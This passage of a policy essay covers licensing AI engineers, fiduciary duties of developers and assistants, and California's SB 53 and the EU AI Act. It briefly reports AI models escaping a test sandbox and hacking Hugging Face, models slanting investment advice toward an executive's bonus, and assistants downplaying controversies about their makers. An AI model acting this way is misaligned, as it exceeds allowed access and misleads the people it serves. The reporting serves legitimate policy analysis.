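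The seal can also make an engineer answerable for other people's work. In 1981 walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. According to Sharma, an engineer had approved an unsafe design change by word of mouth, assuming that someone else would check it. The engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, but the American Society of Civil Engineers held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. The society could discipline him only as a member, but Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers involved.

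Suppose the law required a licensed engineer's seal on any face recognition system for the police. The camera company's engineer would learn of a release in time because it couldn't happen without her. She would have a strong reason to demand the results of tests in poor light, since signing without them would put her licence at risk. The manager couldn't sign in her place unless he had a licence too. The requirement would therefore give her notice, facts and freedom from being overruled, which are most of what the professors on the company's board lacked.

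The engineer's weak point is that her manager can dismiss her for refusing to sign and look for someone more willing. If each engineer he asks has a 10% chance of agreeing, he has about a 65% chance of finding a willing one among ten. The law could make this harder by requiring every refusal to be recorded and the next engineer to answer it in writing. An engineer who signed after reading her reasons would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

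The seal may also make engineers too cautious, because the licensing board can end an engineer's career for approving a dangerous system but does not penalise her for blocking a good one. Employers press engineers to approve systems, but there is no reason to expect that pressure to exactly offset the caution.

### Who wants to license AI developers

Mittelstadt called it a "regulatory oddity" that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. Sharma's licensing proposal is the most detailed. Her federal board would define AI engineering, test applicants, require training in safety and ethics, and discipline those who fell below its standards. It would license people who build commercial products but exempt academic research and open-source work. That boundary could be hard to apply, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging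 Face were still in testing, and a company might call that research.

The security expert Bruce Schneier connected the proposal with older calls to license software engineers in *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier on Security, 2024). The proposal also came up at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

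In Britain the main supporter of licensing is BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, formerly the British Computer Society. Its campaign draws on the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software called Horizon made money appear to be missing from local branches. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. In June 2024 the institute's president, Alastair Revell, promised to discipline any member the inquiry found to have broken the institute's code. He added that "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them" (Say, 2024, *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be ‘struck off’*). He wanted chartered status, the institute's professional qualification, to become a licence to practise in areas such as AI.

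BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommends requiring registration only for technology jobs in the public sector, including contractors' jobs. A police force buying the station system would then have to insist on registered engineers, but the camera company could still employ anyone on systems it sold to private buyers. This is weaker than a medical licence, but it would have covered Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon to the state-owned Post Office.

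BCS also commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults. In the poll, 85% wanted a compulsory register and code of conduct for IT professionals whose systems affect the public, "like doctors or lawyers", and 82% wanted registered or chartered status for people in high-impact AI roles. Support for the principle is strong, but the reported questions don't cover what registration would cost or who might lose work. BCS has an interest in the answer because it runs its own register.

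Critics of the campaign point out that the Post Office used lawyers, who already needed a licence, to bring its prosecutions. HackerNoon's *How We Risk Learning the Wrong Lessons From the Horizon IT Scandal* argues that the legal regulators failed along with everyone else and calls the institute's proposal opportunistic. The point about the lawyers is serious, because they could have lost their livelihoods for misconduct and the prosecutions still went on for years.

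Governments may license the people who check AI before they license the people who build it. In September 2025 the British government announced plans for a profession of AI assurance, with its own code of ethics, according to BCS's *Government launches Roadmap to Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*. Illinois has already ordered audits of AI developers, but CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) points out that the profession its law describes doesn't exist yet. Auditors would be easier to license than developers, since there are fewer of them and clients pay for their signature.

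Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a bill before the US Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require AI laboratories to get a permit for advanced work. Employees who took part in serious violations could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Such a ban could end a career without requiring people to pass an exam to enter the field.

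### No standard to judge by

A board needs to know what careful work is before it can discipline an engineer for careless work. The law scholar Bryan Choi has considered holding software developers to a professional standard in malpractice suits, but Sharma notes that Choi doubts this would work for AI engineers, because their field is so new and has so little agreement on standards.

Sharma thinks this gets the order wrong, and that licensing is how a field comes to agree. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument would keep using it without sterilising it. Medicine raised its standards while introducing licences and harder exams. It still has large gaps in its knowledge, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Sharma wants AI engineers to write guidelines as thorough as the American manual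 for diagnosing mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years.

AI changes so quickly that a guideline for testing the models of 2026 might be useless by 2032. A board could begin with narrower rules that are likely to last, such as requiring teams to record how they test a system and to disclose known failures. The camera company's engineer could use both rules now.

In malpractice cases, courts generally compare a professional with respectable colleagues, while in an ordinary negligence case a jury may decide that a whole industry was careless. Sharma favours the malpractice standard and rightly calls it fair to engineers who hold a reasonable minority opinion. But if every camera company skips tests in poor light, skipping them becomes normal practice, and a passenger whom the police wrongly arrest may find it harder to win under that standard.

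### Large teams, closed doors and foreign suppliers

Large teams build AI systems, and Mittelstadt observes that often no single member fully understands the result. Sharma would apply the Kansas City rule to AI, making whoever gives final approval answer for everything from the choice of data to the last safety tests. This would stop people from assuming that someone else had checked. However, nobody can calculate everything a large language model will do the way an engineer can calculate the load on a walkway. The person who signs might also become a scapegoat for executives' decisions. Mittelstadt sees a similar danger in professional ethics generally, which can turn attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies that employ them.

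Economists have long complained that licences keep people out of work and raise prices. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, by Sharma's figures, and she concedes that some requirements are hard to defend, such as making cosmetologists train for ten times as many days, on average, as emergency medical technicians. She replies that even the harshest critics accept licences where customers can't judge the quality of a service for themselves, as a passenger walking under a camera plainly can't. She also thinks a licence could help small companies, because an engineer who left a large one could show investors independent proof of her skill. That seems optimistic, because a start-up would also have to pay for its engineers' training and insurance, which a large company could afford more easily.

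A company could avoid a national licence by moving its engineers abroad, and many teams already work across several countries. Medicine faces the same problem when doctors read scans remotely, and American states generally require those doctors to hold a licence where the patient is. A similar rule for AI would apply where a system is used. The police could then refuse any system for the railway station that lacked a licensed engineer's signature, even if a team overseas had built it. Such a rule would work less well for a model that anyone can download.

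### When AI writes the code

In *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, Bellack (2026) proposes licensing software engineers to specify what AI agents should build and to review the result. A licence for writing code makes less sense if agents write it, so Bellack compares these engineers to architects, who are licensed even though they don't lay bricks. An American architect typically spends more than a decade between starting college and getting a licence, and learns by working on plans under a licensed architect's supervision. Bellack takes the comparison from a book that Steve McConnell published in 1999, during the argument over licensing in Texas, and applies it to AI agents instead of human builders.

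Bellack also worries about where the reviewers will come from. Junior engineers used to learn on small, low-risk jobs, which agents now do. Architecture at least shows that a profession can train people without having them do the manual work first.

Bellack offers less on how to handle the quantity of code. He describes an engineering manager who could cut his team of ten to three or four because agents make each person so productive. If four people produce as much as the ten did, each has to review two and a half times as much code. A licensed engineer might then sign work she had only skimmed. A board could punish her afterwards, but it would do better to limit how much one person may approve, as some countries limit how long a lorry driver may drive.

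Another proposal would give the licence to the AI service itself. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model law under which a state could license a company to diagnose and treat patients through AI, with no human supervising each case. Versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the institute published a new one that September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

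An understaffed state office would therefore approve services whenever it fell behind on reviews. After a serious failure, the state might revoke the company's licence, but the engineers who built the service could take the same jobs elsewhere the following week. Unless the law prevented it, the owners could also set up a new company and apply again.

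## Whom a developer serves: the fiduciary aim in medicine and computing

A medical board that takes away a surgeon's licence has to explain what the surgeon should have done instead, usually starting from the patient's interests. A board for AI engineers would have no such obvious starting point. An engineer may, for example, work for a company that sells cameras to the police, who point them at passengers. The first of Mittelstadt's four differences between medicine and AI development is that doctors share an aim and owe their patients a fiduciary duty, while developers have no equivalent of a patient.

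### What makes a duty fiduciary

A fiduciary relationship involves someone who depends on another person's judgement and can't easily check it. The dependent person, called the beneficiary, entrusts the other with power over something important, such as their savings or their body. The fiduciary owes them loyalty, which means using that power for the beneficiary's good and not for private gain. Lawyers and investment advisers are fiduciaries as well as doctors, as Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*

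Loyalty requires more than ordinary business honesty. A shop assistant may steer a customer towards the camera that pays the best commission. But a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from has broken her duty, even if the investment does well (Lange, 2026, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*). The beneficiary can agree to such an arrangement only if the trustee tells them about it first.

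According to Lange, this duty requires an undertaking as well as power over other people: the fiduciary has promised, openly or by implication, to act in the beneficiary's interest, and the beneficiary reasonably relies on the promise. Power doesn't create the duty by itself, since employers have a great deal of power over their employees without being their fiduciaries.

### How the patient's interest settles conflicts

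Medicine fits this definition closely. Illness pushes people to seek help from someone who knows much more than they do, and to let that person examine their bodies and ask about their private lives. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Mittelstadt (2021) traces the doctor's obligations to this vulnerability. He adds that a doctor must agree to each treatment, and is therefore a gatekeeper who shares responsibility for what happens to the patient.

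Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs for high blood pressure. Both work, but the first is risky for people with weak kidneys, and this patient has weak kidneys. The first drug's maker pays the doctor $5,000 a year to give lectures, and the hospital gets a discount for using it. A doctor loyal to her patient must disregard both the payment and the discount, so she prescribes the second drug and doesn't need to consult anyone. If the second drug's maker paid her instead, she could still prescribe it, but she should tell the patient about the money.

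The same aim limits what the patient can demand. Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, write that professionals tend to have clients, whose needs they should meet, while sales clerks have customers, whose wishes they try to satisfy. For example, a doctor shouldn't prescribe barbiturates, which are addictive sedatives, just because the patient wants them.

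Doctors still disagree about who should decide what is good for a patient. In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship. In one the doctor decides and the patient assents, while in another the doctor supplies the facts and the patient chooses. If a violinist refuses a drug because it makes her hands shake, the models differ on how hard her doctor should argue. But in all four, the doctor's aim is her own good. The Emanuels rejected a fifth model, in which the doctor chooses a treatment to serve a goal other than the patient's good, such as scientific progress.

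### A loan with no patient

Now suppose a team at a bank is tuning a model that decides who gets a $10,000 loan. The bank earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. The model gives 100 applicants the same score. Of these, 80 would repay and 20 would default, but nobody can tell in advance which is which. The team has three options:

| Setting | Result for the bank | Result for the 100 applicants |
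|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | $0 | 80 miss a loan they would have repaid, and 20 avoid a default |
| Lend at the normal price | Loses $20,000 | 80 get a cheap loan, and 20 default |
| Charge each borrower $500 more | Earns $20,000 | 80 get a dearer loan, and 20 default |

(The last row assumes that the extra charge doesn't cause more defaults.)

Many applicants would accept a 20% risk of default to get the cheap loan, much as a patient might accept a risky drug. If the team owed applicants the loyalty a doctor owes a patient, it would lend at the normal price, and the bank would lose money on every such group, whereas a doctor doesn't normally pay for a patient's better drug.

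A regulator would want the bank to stay solvent, which is a reason to oppose the cheap loans. But it might also object to the bank refusing all 100 applicants if most of them belong to one ethnic group. Mittelstadt argues that without a common goal, ethical decision-making becomes competitive instead of cooperative, and this would probably happen in the lending team's meetings.

### Employers, shareholders and strangers

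The claim that computing has no equivalent of a patient rests on three premises that are each only partly true: developers answer to employers, employers answer to shareholders, and the people affected are often neither customers nor known to the developer.

Most computing professionals work for an employer, and Loui and Miller point out that their tie to clients and the public may be indirect. An engineer who writes software for a kitchen appliance might not work for the appliance's manufacturer or ever meet the people who cook with it. Many doctors are employees too, but their first obligation is still to their patients, even though a hospital has legitimate concerns about its budget. A developer who put passengers ahead of her employer could not point to a comparable duty. The IEEE's lawyers tried to establish one in the case of the BART engineers, but no judge ruled on their argument.

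Mittelstadt writes that companies and their employees owe their principal fiduciary duties to shareholders. This is slightly wrong for employees, who owe their duty to the company, but close to the law for directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. A Meta shareholder sued the company's directors there, arguing that they should consider the harm Meta did to the wider economy because most of its investors also own shares in many other companies. His complaint cited reports of internal research in which heavier use of Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls.

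The judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* dismissed the case, explaining that directors owe their duties to a company's stockholders as investors in that company (Laster, 2024). He compared the alleged harms to pollution, which legislators can prohibit or tax. He was deciding whom the directors served, so he didn't rule on whether Meta had caused the harms. He also noted that a company can write a different duty into its charter. OpenAI's directors already work under a different rule, which requires them to consider only its mission when they decide about safety.

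A company can know exactly who depends on its decision and still owe them no loyalty. The camera company does not know the station's passengers, but the bank knows its loan applicants' names, incomes and addresses, and some of them may have had accounts there for years.

### What the codes leave out

Computing's own codes seem to supply the missing aim. IEEE members promise to put the public first, and the first principle of the ACM's code, as quoted in Communications of the ACM, states that "all people are stakeholders in computing".

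"All people" includes a passenger who objects to the cameras, another who hopes they will catch her violent ex-husband, and the camera company's shareholders. A member who tries to serve them all still has to decide whose interests matter more.

These people also cannot easily hold an IEEE member to the promise. A patient who distrusts her doctor can refuse the treatment, ask for her records, find another doctor or sue. A passenger can refuse the scan only by staying out of the station. If the police stop him by mistake, he could complain to the IEEE about the manager only if he learned the manager's name and the manager was a member. The code would not entitle him to see the test results or receive compensation. This comparison suggests that computing lacks a definite beneficiary who can enforce the duty.

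### Civil engineers have no patient either

Civil engineering complicates that answer. An engineer who designs a bridge will never meet most of the people who drive across it, yet she has a strong professional duty to them. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) *Code of Ethics* puts protecting the public's health, safety and welfare above everything else. It also ranks its members' duties in case they conflict. Society comes first, followed by the natural and built environment, and then the profession. Clients and employers come fourth, ahead only of peers.

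If a client or employer overrules an engineer and may endanger the public, the code also requires her to explain the likely consequences to them clearly and promptly. She must report misconduct to the authorities where public safety requires it.

A code wouldn't bind an engineer much by itself, as the ACM's experience suggests. But the authorities won't permit a bridge without a licensed engineer's seal, and a state board can take her licence away. Drivers don't have to enforce her duty because the board can. So a profession doesn't need a definite beneficiary if somebody with real power acts on the public's behalf.

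Civil engineers also have an aim that is easier to share. A bridge's users and its owner all want it to stay up, so "protect the public" gives the engineer fairly clear guidance about how strong to make it. The phrase gives much less guidance on whether to run a motorway through a poor neighbourhood, where residents and commuters want different things. Some AI development, such as software that controls a train's brakes, resembles the bridge, but the lending model and the station system are more like the motorway.

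### The business side of medicine

Medicine is less united around the patient's interests than the contrast with computing suggests. An insurer may refuse to pay for the better blood pressure drug, and a hospital's owners may prefer the operations that earn the most. Public health can also conflict with the interests of an individual patient. An antibiotic prescribed just in case might help one patient slightly while making resistant bacteria a little more common for everyone else. And when two patients need the last bed in intensive care, a doctor can't choose between them by being loyal to both.

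Mittelstadt anticipates part of this objection. He concedes that hospitals must stay financially sustainable and balance individual patients' interests against public health, and that private companies develop many new therapies. But he calls the similarity to AI superficial, because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients' well-being to profit. In his view, the laws that applied to AI, such as data protection law, varied in their effects and were limited in scope. He also says commercial pressures are weaker on doctors than on developers, though he offers no measurements.

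This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If regulation keeps patients first when a hospital's owners have other priorities, then even in medicine the shared aim depends on legal accountability, which Mittelstadt lists as a separate difference between medicine and AI. He comes close to accepting this when he writes that a principled approach to AI could count as a success if regulation gave users and data subjects clear fiduciary protection.

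### Whether the aim or the penalty came first

Sociologists have long disagreed about how professions come to serve the public. On one traditional view, which Loui and Miller echo, the public lets a profession's members control their own training and licensing, and in return they promise to serve the public good. From the 1970s, sociologists such as Eliot Freidson and Magali Sarfatti Larson saw professions more suspiciously, as groups that had won control of a market with the state's help and used the language of service to defend it. If they are right, doctors may owe much of their unity to licensing.

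The history of medicine and computing shows no fixed order between writing down duties and enforcing them. The American Medical Association adopted its code in 1847, after many states had repealed their medical licensing laws, and licensing only spread again from the 1870s. Doctors therefore had written duties to patients decades before most of them could lose their livelihoods for a breach.

Civil engineers were licensed long before their code emphasised service to the public. Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907, but the code of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) dealt mainly with business obligations to clients and employers until 1976, according to Hoke (2008) in *The Seven Fundamental Canons of ASCE's Code of Ethics*. ASCE then rewrote it to emphasise service to the profession and the public. The code's current ranking of five groups dates only from October 2020 (ASCE,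 2021).

Lawmakers therefore needn't wait for AI developers to agree on whom they serve. A statute could name the beneficiary, and professional habits might follow. But whoever writes a statute for the lending team will have to specify to what extent the bank must put applicants' interests ahead of its own when the cheaper loan would lose money.

### Information fiduciaries

The best-known proposal for creating such a duty by law comes from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. He set it out on his blog, Balkinization (2014), and developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016). Balkin compares online companies to doctors and lawyers because the companies learn a great deal about their users, who can't see what happens to the information. He would give the companies duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and require them to ensure that anyone who receives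 the data accepts the same duties.

The proposal is narrower than a doctor's duty. Balkin's definition, which Haupt (2020) quotes in *Platforms as Trustees*, covers only what a company does with information it learns through its dealings with someone. Such a duty might stop the bank from selling an applicant's details to a payday lender, but it wouldn't oblige the bank to give her a loan. The duty would be hard to apply to the station's passengers, since they never chose to deal with the camera company.

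In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill similar to Balkin's proposal. In the debate that followed, the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, and argued that the idea was most useful as a model for legislation.

The main opposition came from Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) feared that the idea would make people complacent about the power of online platforms. They also saw a conflict with the duties that Facebook's directors already owed to shareholders. Because the company's money comes from advertisers, what is good for users is often bad for shareholders.

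In a *Symposium* post summarizing their argument, Khan and Pozen add that the comparison with doctors fails in other ways. A patient has to describe her symptoms to get treatment, but nobody needs to let Facebook track them across the internet to message their friends. Patients also understand roughly what they have agreed to, whereas in surveys more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that the company collected data to classify their interests and traits.

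Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, answers the point about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020). He argues that Delaware law lets directors pursue profit only within the law. If a statute gave Facebook a duty of loyalty to its users, directors who deliberately broke that duty could be personally liable, even if the breach made money. He adds that financial companies already owe fiduciary duties to clients while having strong interests of their own.

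Tuch seems right that the two duties can coexist. Directors can seek profit while meeting a duty to users, just as they can while obeying a limit on pollution. But Khan and Pozen's worry about incentives still applies. Advertising brought in almost all of Meta's $118 billion revenue in 2021, so the company would have a strong incentive to read "loyalty" as narrowly as the courts allowed. In the earlier inequality, c would be very large, and a modest fine wouldn't outweigh it.

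### Assistants that seem to be on the user's side

AI assistants fit the fiduciary pattern better than social networks do, because people ask them about debts, illnesses and marriages, and they answer as a personal adviser would. Erickson notes that they currently have no fiduciary duty to their users. Under such a duty, an assistant giving advice on small-business loans would have to disclose that its provider had received money from payday lenders. Erickson would place the duty on the companies that design and run the chatbots, in reply to critics who say that a chatbot is a tool and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool.

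Lange argues that whether the duty applies should depend on what the system is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. Someone who has confided in a general-purpose assistant for months would probably be protected, while someone who used a tool once would not. Lange narrows the duty in this way to avoid some of the objections to Balkin's proposal.

Once the duty applies, Lange divides it into four:

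- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its interest in keeping people engaged ahead of their welfare.
- **Care:** it must look for harms that users can't see for themselves, such as a slide into delusion over several months.
- **Candour:** it must tell users about important changes to the system.
- **Good faith:** it must make those changes for purposes consistent with the relationship users have come to rely on.

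Suppose a company trains its assistant partly to increase how many users return each week. The target does little damage if users come back because the advice is good, but flattery might bring them back too, which gives the company a conflict of interest. Lange would require the company to remove the conflict if it can, and otherwise to stop it from influencing decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If neither is possible, the company would have to stop the conflicted activity. He doubts that separating the staff would be enough where the engagement target is built into the training.

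On this account, the company breaches its duty even if no user comes to harm, as the trustee did with her profitable investment. That could make the duty easier to enforce, because an inspector could examine what the company rewarded in training without finding an injured user. But the duty of care also requires the company to watch private conversations more closely to detect a user's slow decline, and Lange acknowledges that this gives it more power over the user.

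He designed these measures for use inside companies and presents them as an addition to regulation. Until a law or regulator requires them, they remain principles, although much more precise than "be fair".

AI companies already make similar promises. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" in deciding how to help users, and OpenAI's rule that its assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. The study found that some AI systems nevertheless play down controversies about the companies that created them.

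American legislators have mostly tried other approaches. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. A duty of loyalty was not among the six most common kinds of provision, though some bills would restrict features that encourage dependency. A New York bill would make operators liable when chatbots give advice reserved for licensed professionals, according to *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators* (Keckley, 2026).

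*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted by three advocacy groups, treats chatbots as products. A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care, and it couldn't use people's chats to target advertising at them. An injured user would have a simpler case than under a fiduciary duty, because she wouldn't need to show whose interests the company had put first. But a user whose assistant had quietly steered her towards a more expensive loan might struggle to argue that this counted as an injury.

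### When the agent is loyal to someone else

The question of whom to serve becomes more pressing when an AI agent deals with others on a user's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that already call companies to negotiate their users' bills. The person who answers may flatter or hurry the agent into giving something away. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that the agent's own provider could also break its loyalty to the user by giving it secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

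An agent can also put an executive's interests ahead of the company's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading AI models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money at first and paid off later. The models could see that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching an income target, and the trials varied whether the company was likely to reach it. The models tilted their advice towards the chief executive's personal gain, although nobody had told them to.

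Even an agent loyal to the right party may do little for outsiders. One that served the bank might charge the 80 reliable borrowers an extra $500 each, and one that served the police might help them scan passengers at the station. *AI Agents and the Law* proposes that agents put their principals' interests first unless that would break the law, so the passengers' protection would depend on what the law forbids.

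## Fines and regulators: whether public law closes the gap

California was the first American state to let a court fine an AI company for breaking its own safety rules. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 doesn't cover the camera company. Its main duties apply only to developers that trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Wrongful police stops of individual passengers fall below that threshold because each stop is a separate incident.

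### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, uses outside testers and manages the risks of models it uses internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework calls for, including the results.

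A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its seriousness, if it breaks its framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, though a customer or rival who spots a violation can complain to him. In November 2025 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

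Bonta's office will often need help from inside the companies, so the law protects some whistleblowers. Suppose a safety tester tells the Attorney General that her employer skipped an assessment, and the company dismisses her two weeks later. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This favours the tester, but she can win only an injunction and her lawyers' fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

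Before the bill passed, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 also gives the state no power to stop a release. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had proposed a tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill.

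### The hack that didn't count

SB 53 faced its first serious challenge when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

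KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to draw out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also concluded the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

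OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, including by extending it to models still in training. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once fought the law.

The state could act in other ways, however. Bonta announced a formal investigation into the hack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena lets him demand evidence that a professional society or a journalist could only ask for. He can also use other state laws and his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, so the company could face consequences for an incident it didn't have to report under SB 53.

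### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The clearest accusation under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give the model a tier from one to three for each risk.

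The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, looked for those tiers and found none for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group alleges at least three violations. According to Fortune (2026), the group had already accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February with an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said both times that it was confident it had complied.

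A dispute about missing tiers should be much easier to settle than one about "unfair surveillance", because anyone can check whether a document contains a tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results. Even so, the potential fine is small. OpenAI could owe at most $12 million, if a court treated each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find only three. California doesn't seem to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far.

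OpenAI did publish other assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical", the highest level. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

Not For Private Gain gives a less flattering account and calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. These are the main differences it identifies:

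| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | They evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | It judges whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
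| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The newer framework is weaker in some respects, but it includes loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. That makes the missing tiers more worrying, since the July hack was a loss of control.

If OpenAI's newer framework is the one SB 53 requires it to follow, the company could abandon a promise that appears only in the older Preparedness Framework without breaching that requirement. The law would still prohibit OpenAI from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore violate the law by claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, but not simply by ignoring it.

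### A fine for promising too much

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

A developer that releases a model without any outside testing breaks its framework if it promised that independent experts would test every model, but not if it said only that it "may" consult them. A lawyer would therefore advise developers to write "may", and SB 53 could end up weakening published commitments.

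The law limits this in two ways. A framework has to address every subject on the list, so a company can't leave out internal use, although a vague paragraph might be enough. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it riskier to make silent revisions like those Zhu found, but a company can still weaken a promise if it explains why.

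There is a good argument for starting this way, since companies know more than legislators about how to test their models, and a standard the state wrote in 2025 might already be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. On that view, the fine is there mainly to make companies disclose what they do, and needn't be large enough to make them give up a profitable model.

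The law also covers behaviour that once had no penalty. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model that violated it. A large developer that did this today could face a lawsuit from the Attorney General.

### Europe's larger penalties

The European Union's AI Act sets many of the rules itself and ties its fines to a company's worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of that revenue, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%.

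Meta's 2021 revenue of $118 billion shows how differently the two systems treat a large company:

| Maximum penalty | Company with revenue just over $500 million | Company with Meta's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $1 million (less than 0.001%) |
| AI Act, general-purpose model | €15 million | About $3.5 billion |
| AI Act, banned practice | €35 million | About $8.3 billion |

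A company with Meta's 2021 revenue takes in $1 million in less than five minutes. A fine that small (F in the earlier inequality) would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing a model on time, even if the company were certain to pay it. A fine of $3.5 billion could matter even if the chance of paying it were only one in ten.

These are maximums, and regulators usually impose less. But European regulators have fined technology companies heavily under other laws. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. The fine was about 1% of Meta's revenue, and the company appealed.

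The AI Act also gives the European Commission something close to a veto over general-purpose models, although a provider can normally release a model without asking the Commission first. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers only became available in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

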